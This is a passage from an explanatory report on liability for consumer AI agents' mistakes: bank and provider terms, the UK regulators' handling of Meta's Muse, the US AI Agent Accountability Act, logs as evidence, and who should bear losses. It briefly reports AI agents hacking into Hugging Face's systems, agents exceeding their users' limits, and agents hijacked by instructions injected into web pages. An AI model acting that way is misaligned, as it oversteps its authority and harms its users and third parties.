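Other banks have taken similar positions. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report from 18 November that PNC had changed its terms that day and that Citizens had emailed its customers a similar warning. The banks say they won't reverse transactions that automated assistants start, even mistaken ones. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review) reports that Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's "own risk", while a JPMorgan Chase agreement effective 1 January 2027 treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

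The principle is older than AI agents. A Citibank card agreement makes cardholders pay for transactions by anyone they let use the account, even transactions they didn't intend to be responsible for. Banks have a real security concern, because they never see what a customer asked her agent to do. But they also have a financial concern, because agents could move savings to accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate would cost US banks $47 billion a year.

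#### AI providers and business customers

AI providers also use contracts to pass on losses. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Suppose a small company builds a broadband agent on that provider's model, and the model misreads 1,000 contracts at a cost of €200 each. The company could owe its users €200,000 and have no contractual claim against the provider.

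Such a clause binds only the companies that signed it, not consumers or regulators, as Frankfurt Kurnit emphasises, so a user could still try to sue the model's developer directly for negligence. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

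### The public response in the UK

DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the four digital regulators on 30 October, explains how current rules apply to personal agents. The DRCF (2026) then wrote to ministers on 16 November. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators' letter expects firms to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later changes against those requirements too. Later changes matter because an update can turn an agent that explains a loan into one that applies for it. In the letter, the regulators also ask companies thinking of working with agent providers, including telecommunications companies, to come forward early.

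Muse's British launch on 24 November was the first big test. That day the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces consumer law, announced that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks. The CMA wants an agent's terms to match its advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The difference from the US terms is large, at least on paper:

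| | US terms for Muse | UK terms for Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Meta pays | $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud | No maximum |
| Mistaken or unauthorised actions by the agent | Meta excludes liability as far as the law allows | Depends on whether Meta used reasonable skill and care |

These details come from Politico's comparison of the American and British terms. An American who lost $5,000 through an ordinary mistake could recover at most $250. A British user has no such limit, but she would have to show that Meta failed to use reasonable skill and care, and a mistake by Muse would not prove that by itself. Meta could reply that it tested the agent thoroughly, warned her about errors and asked for her approval. British law already put this standard into consumer contracts, so the new terms may add less than they seem to. No court has yet applied the standard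 to an AI agent.

The FCA's statement of 24 November addressed the firms that agents transact with. The Paypers reports that regulated firms remain responsible for meeting their obligations, even when they buy an AI system from someone else. They should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asked them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. An agent's provider may need a licence if it arranges credit or starts payments, even if it calls itself a technology company.

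The Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published its own statement the same day. Malcolm (2026) wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that companies must build in privacy from the start and show how they comply. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, and Meta has agreed to report to it voluntarily as Muse develops.

All this has given British users clearer terms and somebody to complain to, but it hasn't settled who pays when an agent misreads a contract. A rule requiring providers to reimburse users for specified errors within a few weeks would help someone who has lost €200 more than a standard of care she has to argue about in court.

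### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The main US proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with a different problem. US hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the proposal on 1 October, after OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

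MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop them.

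The bill would not address a 24-month contract, a hidden commission or an agent that pays the wrong person, unless hacking was involved. Hawley wrote in an opinion piece that it would also make users liable when they deploy agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. An ordinary broadband request is hardly reckless, but telling an agent to get past a company's security by any means might be.

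The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. Its prospects look uncertain because Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### What logs can prove

Whichever rule applies, somebody has to establish what happened. The broadband company can't distinguish a misreading from overreach, because in both cases it sees only that someone used the customer's login to order 24 months of service. Telling them apart takes records from several places.

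| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The company's access log | Someone ordered a 24-month contract with her login | Whether she or an agent did it |
| The agent's signed identifier | Which provider's agent sent the order | What she had asked it to do |
| Her signed mandate | Which limits she approved, and whether the order broke them | Whether she understood them |
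| The provider's record of the task | Her instruction, the pages the agent received, its clicks and her approvals | Why the model made its choice |
| The bank's record | When the payment left and how someone confirmed it | Whether it was what she wanted |

The provider's record is the most useful, as long as it includes the pages as the agent saw them. An injected instruction in a saved review page is good evidence of hijacking. If the page shows "24 months", an agent that recorded 12 in its notes probably misread the term, while one that recorded 24 probably exceeded its scope. The saved page and the clicks still deserve more weight than the model's own explanation.

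A signature can show that nobody changed a record after someone signed it, but not that the record was complete or true to begin with. A log that leaves out the review page will still look intact. The companies that keep the records also have an interest in the outcome of a dispute, so a clause that makes a bank's own records nearly conclusive evidence is worrying.

According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF’s quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the UK regulators want agents to produce auditable records, and want human involvement in decisions with legal consequences to be more than a rubber stamp. A logged approval may prove less than it appears to, depending on what the user was shown. A "yes" to a request that showed only "Continue with your order?" is weak evidence that she accepted a 24-month term, but she will find it hard to blame the agent if the request showed the term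 clearly.

She may also struggle to get the records in time. European data protection law lets her ask the provider for her personal data, but the provider has a month to reply, and her right to withdraw from the contract expires after 14 days. She should therefore withdraw first and argue about the cause later. She can easily keep the order confirmation and her original instruction without anyone's cooperation.

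### Who should bear the loss?

Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply gives that party a reason to do so. Take 100,000 broadband orders in which agents misread the term 1% of the time, at a cost of €200 per mistake, or €200,000 in total. With some invented costs and success rates, the options might compare like this:

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
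| Users | Each spends two minutes checking the order and they catch half the mistakes | €66,667 | €100,000 | €33,333 |
| The agent's provider | It builds a program that compares each order with the user's limits and catches 90% | €50,000 | €180,000 | €130,000 |
| 20 broadband companies | Each spends €5,000 on publishing its terms in a form agents read reliably, which prevents 60% | €100,000 | €120,000 | €20,000 |

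The provider is best placed to check orders because it can build the check once and use it for every order. It can also bear the remaining losses more easily than users can. The mistakes that get past the check cost €20,000, or 20 cents per order. To cover both these losses and the check, the provider would have to charge 70 cents more per order. Without a rule making the provider cover the losses, most users would lose nothing, but a few would lose €200 each.

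This is a good argument for making providers pay when an agent misreads terms or breaks limits the user clearly stated. It is weaker when the instructions are vague, since only the user knows what she wants. If the provider had to pay whenever she was disappointed, she would have little reason to state her limits, and the provider would protect itself by asking her about everything. It would be fair, though, to make the provider pay when the gap is so obvious that any competent agent would have asked about it, as with the €60 fee.

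The broadband company should bear the loss when it caused the mistake or could easily have stopped it, for example if its page hid the contract term or it accepted an order despite a signed 12-month limit. Companies should not have to pay for every mistake made by customers' agents, because they don't control the agents and would respond by refusing to deal with them.

Responsibility for hijacked payments is harder to assign, because the provider can make its agent harder to hijack but the bank can limit the damage. The bank can issue a capped payment mandate instead of relying on a password, or ask the customer to confirm an unfamiliar agent. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to ready* describes a system from the security company BioCatch that does this, and mentions a $100 limit as one possible restriction. It would make sense for the bank to refund the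 customer first, then recover the money from the provider if the agent's defences were inadequate. A bank that offers no safe way to connect an agent has less excuse for putting the whole loss on customers, though customers would still have to report problems quickly.

Strict rules for providers would also affect competition. Meta can pay thousands of €200 claims, but a company with 50,000 users may not survive one bad update. Insurance could spread that risk, although insurers will want evidence of an agent's error rate, which a new company doesn't have. Someone who runs a free open-source agent on her own computer usually has no provider to claim from. The revised directive exempts open-source software that people supply outside any commercial activity, so she would have to weigh the control she gains against paying for the agent's mistakes herself.
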